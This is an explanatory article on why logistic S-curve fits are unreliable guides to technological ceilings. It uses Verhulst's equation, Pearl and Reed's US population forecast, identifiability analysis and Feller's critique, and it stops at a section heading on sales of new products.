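# Why Logistic Curve Fits Are Unreliable Guides to Technological Ceilings

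## What is a logistic curve, and how is a ceiling read from it?

A logistic curve is an S-shaped curve that rises slowly at first, then steeply, then flattens as it approaches a limit. The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst devised it in the 1830s to describe population growth, and scientists have since applied it to epidemics, chemical reactions, the spread of new products and the depletion of oil fields. Technology forecasters find the logistic curve that best matches a technology's past data, such as its sales, market share or speed, and extend that curve into the future. The height at which the curve levels off is their estimate of the ceiling.

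The ceiling, also called the asymptote or saturation level, is the height the curve approaches as it levels off. The inflection point is where growth per year is greatest and the curve turns from speeding up to slowing down. "S-curve" and "sigmoid" refer to any curve that accelerates, slows and levels off. The logistic is the best known of these, and a forecaster who picks a different one can get a very different ceiling.

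### The growth law behind the curve

Start with a quantity y that grows in proportion to its own size, as a population does when food and land are plentiful. Writing y' for growth per year,

y' = k y

The solution is an exponential curve, which doubles at fixed intervals forever. No real population can do that. Cramer (2003), in *The origins and development of the logit model*, recounts how the statistician Quetelet, well aware of the problem, asked his pupil Verhulst to look into it. Verhulst added a resistance that increases as the population does. In modern notation his law is

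y' = k y (1 - y/L)

where L is the ceiling. The factor 1 - y/L is the damping, and it equals the share of the room for growth that is still unused. When y is 1% of L, the factor is 0.99, and the quantity grows almost exactly as if there were no limit. At 10% of L the factor is 0.9, at half it is 0.5, at 90% it is only 0.1, and at the ceiling growth stops. So every logistic curve starts out as an exponential in all but name (which is also why early data say so little about L).

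To get from the growth law to the curve, put everything that involves y on one side and integrate. Since 1 / (y(1 - y/L)) equals 1/y + 1/(L - y), the result is

ln( y / (L - y) ) = k(t - t0)

and solving for y gives

y(t) = L / (1 + exp(-k(t - t0)))

The first of these lines uses the logarithm of y / (L - y), which is the growth already achieved divided by the growth still to come. On a logistic curve, this ratio rises exponentially from beginning to end, even while y is flattening out.

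The curve has three parameters:

- L is the ceiling, in the same units as y.
- k is the growth rate at the very start, before damping takes hold. A k of 0.03 means about 3% a year. It also sets how stretched out the curve is: the climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 4.4/k years.
- t0 is the date of the inflection point. Changing it slides the whole curve earlier or later and leaves its shape alone.

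The inflection point, where growth is fastest, lies at half the ceiling. Growth per year is k times y times (1 - y/L), which, plotted against y, is a parabola that equals zero at y = 0 and y = L and peaks midway, at L/2. Because the parabola is symmetric, the upper half of the S is the lower half turned upside down. The British statistician Udny Yule considered this symmetry a limitation and thought only experience could show how often real growth would follow it. He said so in a 1925 address that Shulman (1997), in *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation*, reprints at length alongside Verhulst's own text.

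A forecaster could read the ceiling, L, from a graph by hand. If the data already show the inflection point, the ceiling is twice its height. If they don't, the forecaster could use the percentage growth rate, which is the growth law divided by y, or k(1 - y/L). Plotted against y, this rate is a straight line that falls from k at y = 0 to zero at y = L. The forecaster could therefore plot each year's percentage growth against the size reached, draw a straight line through the points, and extend it. The size at which the line reaches zero growth is the ceiling. Yule considered this straight line the fundamental property of the logistic and drew a test from it. Percentage growth has to fall from the start, so a quantity whose percentage growth is steadily rising is not on a simple logistic curve.

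### Fitting the curve to data

In practice, software fits the curve, usually by least squares. The program starts with trial values of L, k and t0, subtracts the resulting curve's height from the observed value at each date in the record, squares the differences, and adds up the squares. Squaring stops misses above and below the curve from cancelling, and makes one large miss count for more than several small ones. The program then adjusts the three values slightly and repeats the calculation until no small adjustment reduces the sum. The final L is the published ceiling. The sum includes only dates in the record, so the program chooses the curve solely by how closely it matches past data.

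An older method, which needs no computer, is to pick three points from the record and solve for the single logistic curve that passes through them. Three points are enough because the curve has three unknowns. With perfect data from a truly logistic process, this would recover the ceiling exactly. Crozier explains in *Forecasting s-curves is hard* that the method fails in practice because real observations scatter around any curve, partly through measurement error and partly because the S-curve model is only an approximation.

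### Other S-curves

Verhulst wrote that one could make infinitely many hypotheses about how growth weakens, and he chose the simplest for his damping term. Later writers chose others, and the three most common alternatives put the inflection point in different places.

- The Gompertz curve has a percentage growth rate that shrinks by a constant proportion each year. Its inflection point comes early, at about 37% of the ceiling (1/e), and a long, slow approach follows.
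- The Bass curve, a standard model for sales of new products, has two kinds of buyer: some buy unprompted, at a rate p, and others copy earlier buyers, at a rate q. Its inflection point lies at (q - p)/2q of the ceiling, a little under half when copying dominates. If p is larger than q there is no inflection point, and growth slows from the first day.
- The Richards curve adds a fourth parameter, ν, and replaces the damping with 1 - (y/L)^ν. Its inflection point can fall almost anywhere: at half the ceiling when ν = 1, at 58% when ν = 2, and close to the Gompertz value when ν is near zero.

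If growth is fastest at a height of 100, a logistic curve puts the ceiling at 200 and a Gompertz curve puts it at 272. The gap can be much wider with real data. In *Forecasting the U.S. Population with the Gompertz Growth Curve*, the statistician Pflaumer fitted both curves to the same US census counts from 1790 to 2010. For 2010, the logistic gave 304 million people and the Gompertz 307 million, against an actual 309 million, but the logistic's ceiling was 485 million and the Gompertz's was 1.37 billion. Verhulst's early estimates for Belgium also depended on the equation he chose. By Cramer's account, his logistic gave a limit of 6.6 million people, which rose to 9.5 million when he changed the form of the term that slows growth in 1847.

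### Three things that go by the name of ceiling

The same L appears in the equation whatever y measures, which makes it easy to overlook how different these ceilings are.

The ceiling is easiest to set when the quantity being forecast is a share. The percentage of US adults who own a smartphone, for example, cannot exceed 100, and a forecaster knows this before collecting any data. The true ceiling may be lower because, as Crozier notes, some people will never get a smartphone, but the possible error is small once most people have bought one. A forecaster who assumes a ceiling of 100% has only k and t0 left to estimate.

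A cumulative total, such as units of a product ever sold or barrels of oil ever pumped from a region, can only go up and must level off when sales or pumping end. It certainly has a ceiling, but the size of that ceiling is harder to determine, because the amount of oil worth extracting depends on prices and drilling methods as well as on geology. The inflection point of the cumulative curve appears as a peak on a chart of yearly output. The geologist M. King Hubbert used this reasoning in 1956 to predict that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, use the forecast as a cautionary example and note that later papers kept announcing an imminent peak while world production went on increasing.

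The ceiling is hardest to determine for a level of performance, such as the speed of an aircraft or the number of calculations a chip makes per second, because there is no 100% and no stock to use up. Physics may impose a limit, but it is often so far above present machines that it gives no guidance for the next few decades. The growth law also loses much of its justification. The term 1 - y/L represents people who have not yet bought when y is a share, and barrels still in the ground when y is oil extracted, but it is hard to say what the unused part of an aircraft's speed would be. A logistic fitted to speed and one fitted to the logarithm of speed will also generally give different ceilings for the same aircraft. For performance, the forecaster has to infer L entirely from the bend in the data.

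### Pearl and Reed's ceiling for the United States

A national population is close to the hardest case for estimating a ceiling, because land is finite but nobody can look up how many people it will support. In 1920 the biologist Raymond Pearl and the mathematician Lowell Reed, both at Johns Hopkins University, estimated the number for the United States from the curve alone. They had arrived at Verhulst's equation without knowing of his work. Their reasoning, which Shulman reprints, was that a population grows in proportion to its size and to the "still unutilized potentialities of population support" in its territory. A thinly settled country encourages large families and attracts immigrants, and both effects weaken as it fills up.

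Pearl and Reed drew a logistic curve through the US census counts of 1790, 1850 and 1910 and got a ceiling of 197.27 million people. The curve's inflection point falls in 1914, four years after their last observation, so the fit used no data from the half of the curve where growth slows.

The forecast then did well for a long time. In the table, the forecasts and the counts up to 1940 come from Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940), in *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, and the later counts from the State of Wyoming's *U.S. Decennial Census Population*. (The later counts include Alaska and Hawaii, which make up less than 1% of the total.)

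| Year | 1920 forecast (millions) | Census count (millions) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 107.4 | 105.7 | +1.6% |
| 1930 | 122.4 | 122.8 | -0.3% |
| 1940 | 136.3 | 131.4 | +3.7% |
| 1950 | 148.7 | 151.3 | -1.7% |
| 1960 | 159.2 | 179.3 | -11.2% |
| 1980 | 174.9 | 226.5 | -22.8% |
| 2000 | 184.7 | 281.4 | -34.4% |
| 2020 | 190.3 | 331.4 | -42.6% |

The forecast stayed within 4% for four decades, which is a respectable record, but the ceiling was much less accurate. The United States had 195.6 million residents in July 1966 and 197.5 million in July 1967, according to yearly estimates in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Population* table, so it passed its supposed limit within half a century. By July 2025 it had 341.8 million residents, 73% above the limit, according to the bureau's *Growth in the U.S. Resident Population*. Pearl later put the world's limit at 2 billion, which its population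 had passed by 1930, according to *Will the Earth Ever Fill Up* in the magazine Nautilus.

Yule's test shows when US population growth departed from the logistic curve. On such a curve, percentage growth can only fall, and US growth did fall, to about 0.6% a year in the mid-1930s. By 1957 it was back up to 1.8%, when the 1920 curve implied less than 0.7%. Pearl and Reed had always said that their forecast would hold only if no serious change in economic, social or natural conditions intervened, and that they would fit a new curve if one did. That condition was honest, but it made the ceiling much less useful, since nobody in 1920 could know whether it would be met.

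As promised, they refitted the curve in 1940. Working with their colleague Joseph Kish, they used least squares on all sixteen censuses, including that year's low count, and the ceiling dropped to 184 million. The new curve clearly fit the sixteen counts better, with a typical error of 0.88 million people against 1.37 million for the old one. But its forecast for 1950 was worse. It gave 143.8 million, which was 7.5 million too low, while the old curve missed by less than 3 million. The population passed the revised ceiling by 1962.

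### Why forecasters like the method

Pearl and colleagues remarked that both curves fitted "very well, considering that each is only a three constant curve". A model with many adjustable constants can match almost any record, so a close match with only three looks like evidence that the model reflects something real. Standard forecasting advice is also to keep models simple, and Sandberg and colleagues acknowledge that the logistic seems to follow that advice well.

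The logistic curve also has a plausible causal explanation. A product spreads by word of mouth, or a disease by infection, until few people are left to reach. Most forecasters would rather extend a curve with a cause behind it than an arbitrary polynomial, and since exponential growth has to end eventually, a curve that levels off seems the more responsible choice.

In-sample fit is how closely the curve matches the data that the forecaster used to fit it. Logistic curves often match this data very closely, which is very persuasive on a chart. Cramer describes how Verhulst's first paper, in 1838, showed the curve agreeing very well with the populations of France, Belgium, Russia and the English county of Essex. Seven years later Verhulst used the curve to put the limit for France at 40 million people, but France had 58.7 million when Cramer wrote in 2003.

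## Why does early data say so little about the ceiling?

Logistic curves that fit the data closely often give badly wrong ceilings, as in Verhulst's forecast for France. This happens because the ceiling in the logistic formula affects growth only through the damping, so a forecaster with only early data must estimate the ceiling from a slowdown that has barely begun.

### How large the signal is

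Let u be the height the quantity would have reached with no ceiling at all, growing at its initial rate k from the beginning. The logistic formula can then be written as

y = u / (1 + u/L)

with u = L exp(k(t - t0)). Rearranging gives the shortfall, the fraction by which the logistic lies below its own initial exponential:

(u - y) / u = y/L

A quantity on a logistic curve falls below unlimited exponential growth by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached. The gap is only 5% when the quantity is at 5% of the ceiling, but it grows to 50% at half the ceiling, where it is easy to see on a chart.

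The table shows two quantities that start on the same exponential, which doubles at every step. One has a ceiling of 100 and the other 1,000.

| Unlimited growth (u) | Height if L = 100 | Height if L = 1,000 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 1.96 | 2.00 | 1.8% |
| 4 | 3.85 | 3.98 | 3.5% |
| 8 | 7.4 | 7.9 | 6.7% |
| 16 | 13.8 | 15.7 | 12% |
| 32 | 24.2 | 31.0 | 22% |
| 64 | 39 | 60 | 35% |
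| 128 | 56 | 113 | 51% |

Early data reveals little about the ceiling because logistic curves with very different ceilings can start out almost the same. Suppose two curves start near 1 and grow at the same early rate, but one has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 1,000. After three of their initial doubling times, they have reached 7.4 and 7.9. After seven, they have reached 56 and 113.

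Even the 7% gap overstates the evidence a forecaster has, because the forecaster must estimate the starting height and growth rate from the same few observations as the ceiling. On a logarithmic scale, an exponential is a straight line, and an approaching ceiling bends it slightly downwards. Lowering the growth rate tilts the line and changing the starting height shifts it, and together these adjustments can match most of a slight bend.

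An exponential with no ceiling, multiplying by 1.956 at each step instead of 2, passes within 1% of the first four heights in the L = 100 column. By the last row, the exponential reaches 109, while the true curve is at 56. To detect the ceiling from those four heights, the forecaster would need observations accurate to better than 1%, and the quantity itself would have to stay that close to a smooth curve. Annual sales, or the speed of the best available machine, usually fluctuate by more than that for reasons unrelated to any ceiling.

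Extending a straight line through the percentage growth rates by hand has the same problem. If the record stops at 7% of the ceiling, all the points lie in the first 7% of the distance the line has to cover, so a small error in its slope moves the estimated ceiling a long way.

### What a 10% error does to the ceiling

The three-point method gives the simplest way to follow an error through to the forecast. Take three equally spaced observations and write z for 1/y. The formula above becomes 1/y = 1/L + 1/u, and 1/u shrinks by the same factor from each observation to the next. Eliminating that factor leaves

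1/L = (z1 z3 - z2²) / (z1 + z3 - 2 z2)

Suppose the true ceiling is 100 and the observations are 1.961, 7.407 and 24.24. The values of z are 0.51, 0.135 and 0.04125, and the formula correctly returns 1/L = 0.01. The table shows the ceiling the formula gives when only the last observation is wrong, by various percentages. For comparison, it also shows the effect of the same percentage errors when the observations are 9.09, 50 and 90.9, which span most of the climb.

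| Error in the last observation | Ceiling from 1.961, 7.407, 24.24 | Ceiling from 9.09, 50, 90.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| 10% too high | 308 | 114 |
| 10% too low | 56 | 87 |
| 16% too high | No finite ceiling | 124 |

The subtraction in the numerator makes the ceiling estimate sensitive to error. With the early observations, z1 z3 is 0.0210 and z2² is 0.0182. All the information about the ceiling is in the difference between them, and a 10% error in one observation removes two thirds of that difference. With the wider set, these values are 0.00121 and 0.00040, and the same error removes only about a seventh of the difference.

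The quantity grows 3.78-fold between the first and second early observations and 3.27-fold between the second and third. That drop is the only evidence for a limit. If the last reading is 16% too high, the second factor becomes 3.80 and growth seems to have sped up slightly. No logistic curve passes through those three points, which is why the entry is "no finite ceiling".

The errors in the estimated ceiling are also lopsided. The formula gives 1/L, where L is the ceiling, and a 10% error in either direction shifts 1/L by similar amounts, from 0.010 down to 0.003 or up to 0.018. The lower value triples the estimated ceiling, while the higher one cuts it by less than half.

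The same test shows how sensitive Pearl and Reed's ceiling for the United States is to a single count. From the census counts for 1790, 1850 and 1910, which were 3.929, 23.192 and 91.972 million, the formula gives the published ceiling of 197.27 million. Had the 1910 count been 5% higher, the ceiling would have been 230 million, and had it been 5% lower, 171 million. This was a fairly favourable case, since the population in 1910 was already almost half the supposed limit. Even with an accurate census, a wave of immigration that raised the population 5% above its long-run path would have moved the ceiling as much as a 5% overcount.

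### What early and late data can determine

Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if the available data can determine its value. *Think before you fit* (2025), a guide for biologists who fit models to data, distinguishes structural identifiability, which means that a parameter can be learned in principle, from practical identifiability, which means that it can be learned from the data one actually has. The ceiling of a logistic curve is structurally identifiable, because three perfect observations determine it, but it is generally not practically identifiable from noisy early data.

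Two studies of biological growth illustrate this statistically. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) reports an extremely wide confidence region when the ceiling is inferred from the early and middle parts of a logistic curve, though the ceiling remains identifiable in principle. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* used simulated measurements of spheroids, which are small balls of tumour cells. Twenty-two measurements over the first five days showed that the maximum size was larger than any yet observed, but put no upper bound on it. The paper calls such a parameter "one-sided identifiable". A technology forecaster in the same position would know only that the ceiling is above today's level.

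The growth rate is much easier to learn early on, and calculus shows why. If the ceiling rises by 1% and the initial exponential stays the same, the height of the curve rises by about y/L percent. If k rises by 1% and the starting height stays the same, the height rises by about kt(1 - y/L) percent, where t is the time since the start. For the curve with a ceiling of 100 that starts out doubling at every step, these effects are:

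| Height reached | Effect of a 1% higher k | Effect of a 1% higher L |
|---|---|---|
| 7.4 | 1.93% | 0.07% |
| 56 | 2.13% | 0.56% |
| 91 | 0.62% | 0.91% |
| 98.8 | 0.11% | 0.99% |

At a height of 7.4, changing the growth rate, k, moves the curve 26 times as far as changing the ceiling, L, by the same percentage. Near the top, the curve's height depends almost entirely on the ceiling. Daly, Gavaghan and colleagues (2018), in *Inference-based assessment of parameter identifiability*, developed a general way to calculate such sensitivities for models built from differential equations. Sandberg and colleagues report that, when applied to S-shaped growth, this method shows that early data inform k but hardly constrain L, and that this reverses after the inflection point.

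Banks, Ernstberger and Grove (2006), in *Standard Errors and Confidence Intervals in Inverse Problems*, showed what this does to a least-squares fit. They gave the software thirteen exact values, with no measurement error, from the start of a logistic curve with a growth rate of 0.8 and a ceiling of 80. The last value was about 0.5, less than 1% of the ceiling. They ran the fit from four starting guesses. One run returned a ceiling of 126, another 53 and a third 6.6, and all three curves typically missed the thirteen values by less than 0.001. The growth rates were 0.799, 0.802 and 0.834. (Since the data were exact, a perfect search would in the end have found 80. Real software stops when further adjustment makes no noticeable difference, and here it stopped wherever it happened to be.)

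Sampling the same period more often made almost no difference. On a second curve, with a ceiling of 17.5, Banks and colleagues estimated the ceiling at 5.1 from 25 exact values and 5.2 from 49 values covering the same period. When they spread 49 values over twice the period, the estimate was 17.6. So a forecaster may gain little by replacing yearly sales figures with monthly ones if the record still ends on the same date.

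Data from the top of that curve constrained the ceiling well but the growth rate poorly. In the four runs that used only values from the last 4% of the climb, estimates of the ceiling fell between 17.3 and 17.6, but estimates of the growth rate ranged from 0.5 to 7.7, against a true value of 0.7.

Biologists can sometimes get around this problem by intervening, for instance by changing how large a population the environment can support. Forecasters can't do that to a technology, and even in the laboratory the timing matters. *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination* (2025) considered experiments that temporarily shift the ceiling of a logistic population. Early shifts helped less than later ones because the ceiling has so little influence on early growth.

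### The valley of equally good fits

The ceiling and the date of the inflection point are hard to separate from each other as well. Early on, the logistic formula is very nearly

y = L exp(-k t0) exp(kt)

so the data determine k and the product L exp(-k t0), and leave the two parts of the product free. A forecaster can double L, move t0 later by one doubling time, and keep almost the same early curve. For a technology that doubles every ten years, a ceiling of 100 with an inflection point in 2040 looks much like a ceiling of 200 with an inflection point in 2050, or 400 in 2060.

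Sandberg and colleagues generated data from a slightly noisy logistic and plotted the mean squared error of curves with different values of the ceiling, L, and the inflection point, t0. With only the earliest data, the error is equally low across a vast range of values. With more data, the low-error region narrows to a long band in which higher ceilings are paired with later inflection points, and the error hardly changes along it. A single minimum appears only when the data cover enough of the curve.

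Least-squares software searches for the parameter values that minimize the squared error. When a wide range of values for L fit almost equally well, the place where the search stops depends on the starting values and on small accidents in the data. The search may also fail to converge. This happened in *Trying to fit a logistic curve* with simulated data from before the inflection point, even though the data came from a logistic curve. A forecast that reports only the final L doesn't show how wide the range of plausible values was.

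### Damping need not be linear

So far we have assumed that growth follows a logistic curve. If it does, the problem is noise in the data, which better measurement would eventually fix. Sandberg and colleagues raise a more serious objection, which holds even for perfect data.

They write the growth law as

y' = k H(y) y

where H(y) is the damping. It starts at 1 when y is zero and falls to zero at the ceiling. The logistic curve is the special case H(y) = 1 - y/L, in which damping falls in a straight line from the very start. That straight line allows a forecaster to take a slight early slowdown and extend it to the point where growth stops. Nothing guarantees that real damping follows it.

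One of their alternatives is

H(y) = min(1, 2 - 2y/L)

In this model, there is no damping until the quantity reaches half its ceiling, L, and from there the damping factor falls linearly to zero. Below L/2 the curve is a pure exponential that does not depend on L. A plot of four such curves from the same start, with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5, shows that each coincides with the higher ones until it reaches half its own ceiling. Even with infinitely many noise-free observations from below that point, it would be impossible to tell the ceilings apart. The ceiling is therefore structurally unidentifiable, in the sense used in the previous section, and so is the date of the inflection point.

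Sandberg and colleagues present this function as a crude approximation to many real cases. Few real processes have such a sharp corner, but the corner isn't essential. The Richards curve is smooth, and with ν = 4 its damping is 1 - (y/L)⁴. When the quantity is at 20% of its ceiling, the growth rate has fallen by 0.16%, compared with 20% for a logistic curve. Perfect data could in principle reveal that ceiling, but no technology's growth rate is known that precisely.

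Seeing the inflection point isn't enough to determine the ceiling either. Sandberg and colleagues drew four curves that are identical up to an inflection point at a height of 0.5, after which the damping falls at different rates. In the first, it keeps falling as in a logistic curve, and the ceiling is 1. In the others, it falls one and a half, two and three times as steeply, and the ceilings are 0.83, 0.75 and 0.67. The rule that the ceiling is twice the height of the inflection point depends on the upper half of the curve mirroring the lower half, and data from the lower half can't confirm this.

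The most realistic example is an epidemic simulated under two sets of assumptions, in a population where group A has 10% of the people and group B has 90%.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Immune in group A | 30% | 10% |
| Immune in group B | 80% | 0% |
| Incubation period in group A | 1 day | 1 day |
| Incubation period in group B | 1 day | 10 days |
| Share of everyone who can catch the disease | 25% | 99% |

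The two case counts are indistinguishable for about 18 days, then separate sharply. In the first version, most of group B can never catch the disease. In the second, all of them can, but they take ten days to become infectious, which slows the epidemic for a while without limiting its size. Sandberg and colleagues say that forecasts made from the early counts "would — and should — have been identical". The same forecast for both epidemics would have been badly wrong about at least one.

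New products have a similar structure. A common scheme divides buyers into innovators, early adopters, an early majority, a late majority and laggards. The inflection point comes where the early majority gives way to the late majority, and the ceiling is the sum of all five groups. Early sales come entirely from the first two groups. If enthusiasts and ordinary households decide in different ways, even years of precise data on enthusiasts don't show how many households will buy.

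### Feller's test of the logistic "law"

A logistic curve can fit a growth record closely even when the assumptions behind it do not hold. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Pearl Verhulst logistic process* cites the US population up to 1920 as an example. Bacterial colonies, human populations and railway networks all seemed to follow the curve, and by the 1930s some writers spoke of a law of growth. The article observes that such matches wrongly gave the logistic the standing of a universal law.

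In 1940, the mathematician William Feller compared the logistic with several other S-shaped functions on S-shaped data from an experiment, in his paper *On the logistic law of growth and its empirical verifications in biology*. According to Winley (2011), in *An Investigation of the Logistic Model of Population Growth*, Feller picked the alternatives at random and ranked all the functions by the usual criteria of fit, and the logistic came last. Feller concluded that the logistic's agreement with observed growth added no significant evidence for it beyond whatever plausibility its derivation already gave it.

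Feller later wrote more bluntly, in a passage reproduced in the quotation collection *William Feller* (2020), that the normal and Cauchy distributions, whose cumulative curves are also S-shaped, could be fitted to the same data as well as the logistic or better. He added that researchers had found both the height and the weight of plants and animals to be logistic, though both cannot be. If height follows a logistic curve and weight rises roughly as the cube of height, for example, then weight follows the cube of a logistic curve, which is not itself logistic. Logistic curves still fit both sets of data well enough to hide the contradiction.

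Others had noticed that a good fit proves little. In *The Gompertz curve as a growth curve*, Winsor saw no particular reason to expect the Gompertz to fit a wider range of data than any other S-shaped curve with three constants. In 1998 the forecasting researchers Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam simulated data from growth processes they had chosen, and found that measures of fit alone were an inadequate guide to which process had produced the data.

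After Feller's argument, the main remaining reason to trust the curve is its derivation, and Winley found a weakness in that too. He modelled a population as a series of random births and deaths, in which each individual's chances of reproducing or dying depend on how many others are alive at that moment. The average size of such a population does not follow the logistic equation exactly. It does so only if the chances depend instead on the average population across all possible histories, which no real animal could respond to. The discrepancy is small when random variation is small relative to the population, so it is probably minor for a country or a mass-market product. Unequal groups of buyers and changing conditions are much larger departures from the simple derivation.

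Feller's result matters to forecasters because it shows that curves that fit the past data similarly can give different ceilings, as the logistic and Gompertz fits to the US census did. If only the logistic had fit well, forecasters would have some reason to prefer its ceiling.

### Certainty that comes from the choice of curve

If the early data contain little information about the ceiling, fitting a formula in which the ceiling is identifiable cannot add any. A family of curves with only three parameters leaves the software fewer values to find, and with moderately good data it will return a definite ceiling and a margin of error. Sandberg and colleagues call this result "spurious certainty".

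A small example shows where the apparent information about the ceiling comes from. Suppose a technology's growth rate started at 10% a year and has fallen to 9.5% by the time the quantity reaches 5. The table gives the ceiling implied by each of three curves in the Richards family, including the logistic, and the growth rate each implies at a quantity of 2.5.

| Damping | Growth rate at a height of 2.5 | Growth rate at a height of 5 | Ceiling |
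|---|---|---|---|
| 1 - (y/L)^0.5 | 9.65% | 9.5% | 2,000 |
| 1 - y/L (logistic) | 9.75% | 9.5% | 100 |
| 1 - (y/L)² | 9.88% | 9.5% | 22 |

To choose among ceilings of 22, 100 and 2,000, the forecaster would have to know the earlier growth rate to within about a tenth of a percentage point. Someone who fits only the logistic gets a ceiling near 100 without ever facing that choice, and almost all of the distance between 5 and 100 comes from the assumption that damping falls in a straight line.

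A standard confidence interval doesn't reveal this, because it covers only the uncertainty that remains if the chosen formula is true. An interval of 80 to 130 from a logistic fit is therefore valid only if growth is logistic. The 22 and the 2,000 lie outside it because they come from curves the forecaster ruled out before fitting. Collecting more data from the same early period can make the problem worse, since the interval narrows while the estimate still depends on the logistic assumption.

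Adding a parameter for the shape of the damping reflects the uncertainty better, but early data barely constrain that parameter either, and the interval may become too wide to be useful. Information about the ceiling then has to come from something other than the early part of the curve. *Think before you fit* recommends measuring additional outputs, improving the structure of the model and using prior knowledge. For a new product, one such measurement would be a survey of people who haven't bought it, because the sales record doesn't yet cover their behaviour.

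## How much of the curve must be seen before the ceiling can be trusted?

The usual answer is half of the curve. It comes from *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), in which Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis fitted logistic curves to some 35,000 simulated data sets. Because they generated the data themselves, they knew each true ceiling and could measure how far the fit missed it. They varied the length of the record and the error on each point, and published look-up tables for other forecasters. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve's range, and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one, with 90% confidence.

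Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, restates the rule with 95% confidence and 40,000 fits. The 1994 figure of 90% is safer to use because it comes from the study itself. It implies that the rule fails one time in ten, rather than one in twenty.

### Where the rule comes out right

A simpler calculation gives much the same answer. In *Accuracy of predicting epidemic outbreaks*, Prasse, Achterberg and Van Mieghem (2022) used the three-point method to calculate how much an error in the last reading distorts the estimated ceiling at different stages of growth. Their example curve reaches its inflection point on day 15. The table applies their formula to that curve, with a true ceiling of 100 and the first reading always on day 0.

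| Day of last reading | Height reached | Ceiling if last reading is 1% low | 1% high | 10% low | 10% high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7 | 25 | None | 3 | None |
| 10 | 7.6 | 86 | 118 | 37 | None |
| 15 | 50 | 98 | 102 | 81 | 124 |
| 20 | 92 | 99 | 101 | 89 | 111 |

("None" means no finite ceiling.)

At the inflection point, a 10% error moves the estimated ceiling by about 20%, as in Debecker and Modis's rule. Five days earlier, the same error either cuts the estimate by nearly two thirds or leaves the fit with no ceiling. Most of the improvement comes shortly before the inflection point, and waiting until day 20 improves the estimate comparatively little. If growth is logistic, it is therefore sensible to start taking the estimated ceiling seriously at the halfway point.

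### What the rule takes for granted

Debecker and Modis fitted logistic curves to data generated from logistic curves, so their 20% margin doesn't account for the possibility that growth follows another formula. A logistic ceiling is 26% below a Gompertz ceiling with the same inflection point, so choosing the wrong one of these two curves would produce an error larger than 20% even with perfect data.

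Their fitting method, which minimises chi-square, also treats the error on each point as independent of the others. Independent errors partly cancel, so a record with many points gives a better estimate of the ceiling than one with few. But a recession can hold sales below their long-run path for several years in a row, and those errors all shift the estimate in the same direction. Thirty yearly figures may then estimate the ceiling little better than a handful of independent ones.

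The error on each data point is also hard to know. Modis explains that the relevant error is the distance from the underlying growth curve, which can be large even if the records are perfect. In his example, the count of Nobel laureates during the Second World War is exact but falls well below the trend because prizes were not awarded. He concludes that forecasters can generally make only rough estimates of these errors. Records can also be poor. When he returned to US AIDS figures after ten years, some of the old numbers had changed by up to 80%.

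The most awkward condition is that half of the curve must be visible, because checking it requires knowing the ceiling. Modis's version refers to half of the *fitted* curve, which a forecaster can check, but a fit with too low a ceiling will overstate how much of the curve has been seen.

The rule failed for Pearl and colleagues' 1940 refit for the United States. The refit put the ceiling at 184 million, so the data appeared to cover 71% of the climb, and census errors were far below 10%. Under the rule, the true ceiling should have been at most about 230 million, but the country had 281 million people by 2000.

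### Five points before the inflection point

Sandberg and colleagues tested what happens when the data stop earlier. They took a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, a growth rate of 1 and an inflection point at time 0, and sampled it at times -5, -4, -3, -2 and -1. They added random noise to each of the five true heights, which range from 0.007 to 0.27. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, larger than any of the first three heights and almost a fifth of the last.

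They estimated the parameters by Bayesian updating, which starts with a prior (how plausible each value is before seeing any data) and revises it using the observations. Under their prior, every ceiling between 0 and 2 was equally likely. They repeated the estimation 500 times with fresh noise, both with the growth rate unknown and with it known.

| | Growth rate unknown | Growth rate known |
|---|---|---|
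| Average estimated ceiling (true value 1) | 0.88 | 1.04 |
| Standard deviation across the 500 repeats | 0.14 | 0.19 |

These errors look small for such poor data in large part because of the prior. Its range of 0 to 2 is centred on the true ceiling of 1, so a forecaster with no data would have estimated the ceiling correctly. It also excluded every ceiling above 2, and data from the early part of a curve are especially poor at ruling those out. Real forecasters have no such prior. Sandberg and colleagues also caution that the uncertainty in any single trial is far larger than the averages suggest.

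Their conclusion that knowing the growth rate gives better estimates holds only for the average, which moves from 12% too low to 4% too high. The individual estimates are more scattered when the growth rate is known, which roughly cancels the improvement. The typical error of a single forecast is about 0.18 with the growth rate unknown and 0.19 with it known.

### Why fits so often say "halfway"

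The low average of 0.88 is consistent with a wider pattern. Sandberg and colleagues describe two biases in S-curve fits made before the inflection point. The fits tend to place the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling close to twice the current level. For a logistic curve, these biases are equivalent because the height at the inflection point is half the ceiling.

The bias appeared in a simulated epidemic when a logistic curve was refitted with each new day of data. The estimated inflection point kept moving forward with the forecast date until the real one came, around day 20. Until then, each day's forecast implied that growth was about to slow.

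In Modis's experience, the fitted curve similarly flattens "as early and as low as it is allowed", and noisier data make this worse because they allow more room. The table for Prasse and colleagues' curve suggests another reason why published ceilings lean low. If the last reading is too low, the fit gives a low ceiling that a forecaster can publish, but a reading that is too high may leave no finite ceiling to publish.

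Sandberg and colleagues note that for someone who knows only a technology's current level, the best guess for its ceiling is twice that level, under a common way of representing ignorance about the scale of a quantity. But they also point out that a growing quantity spends little time near the halfway mark, because it grows fastest there. A logistic curve takes about three times as long to climb from 1% to 10% of its ceiling as from 40% to 60%. A forecaster who picks a random moment in a technology's history is therefore more likely to find it near the bottom or the top of the curve than in the middle.

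The bias also makes the rule of half the curve unreliable. A fit that puts the inflection point at the present always implies that half the curve has been seen, so it appears to qualify for the 20% margin.

### Sales of new products

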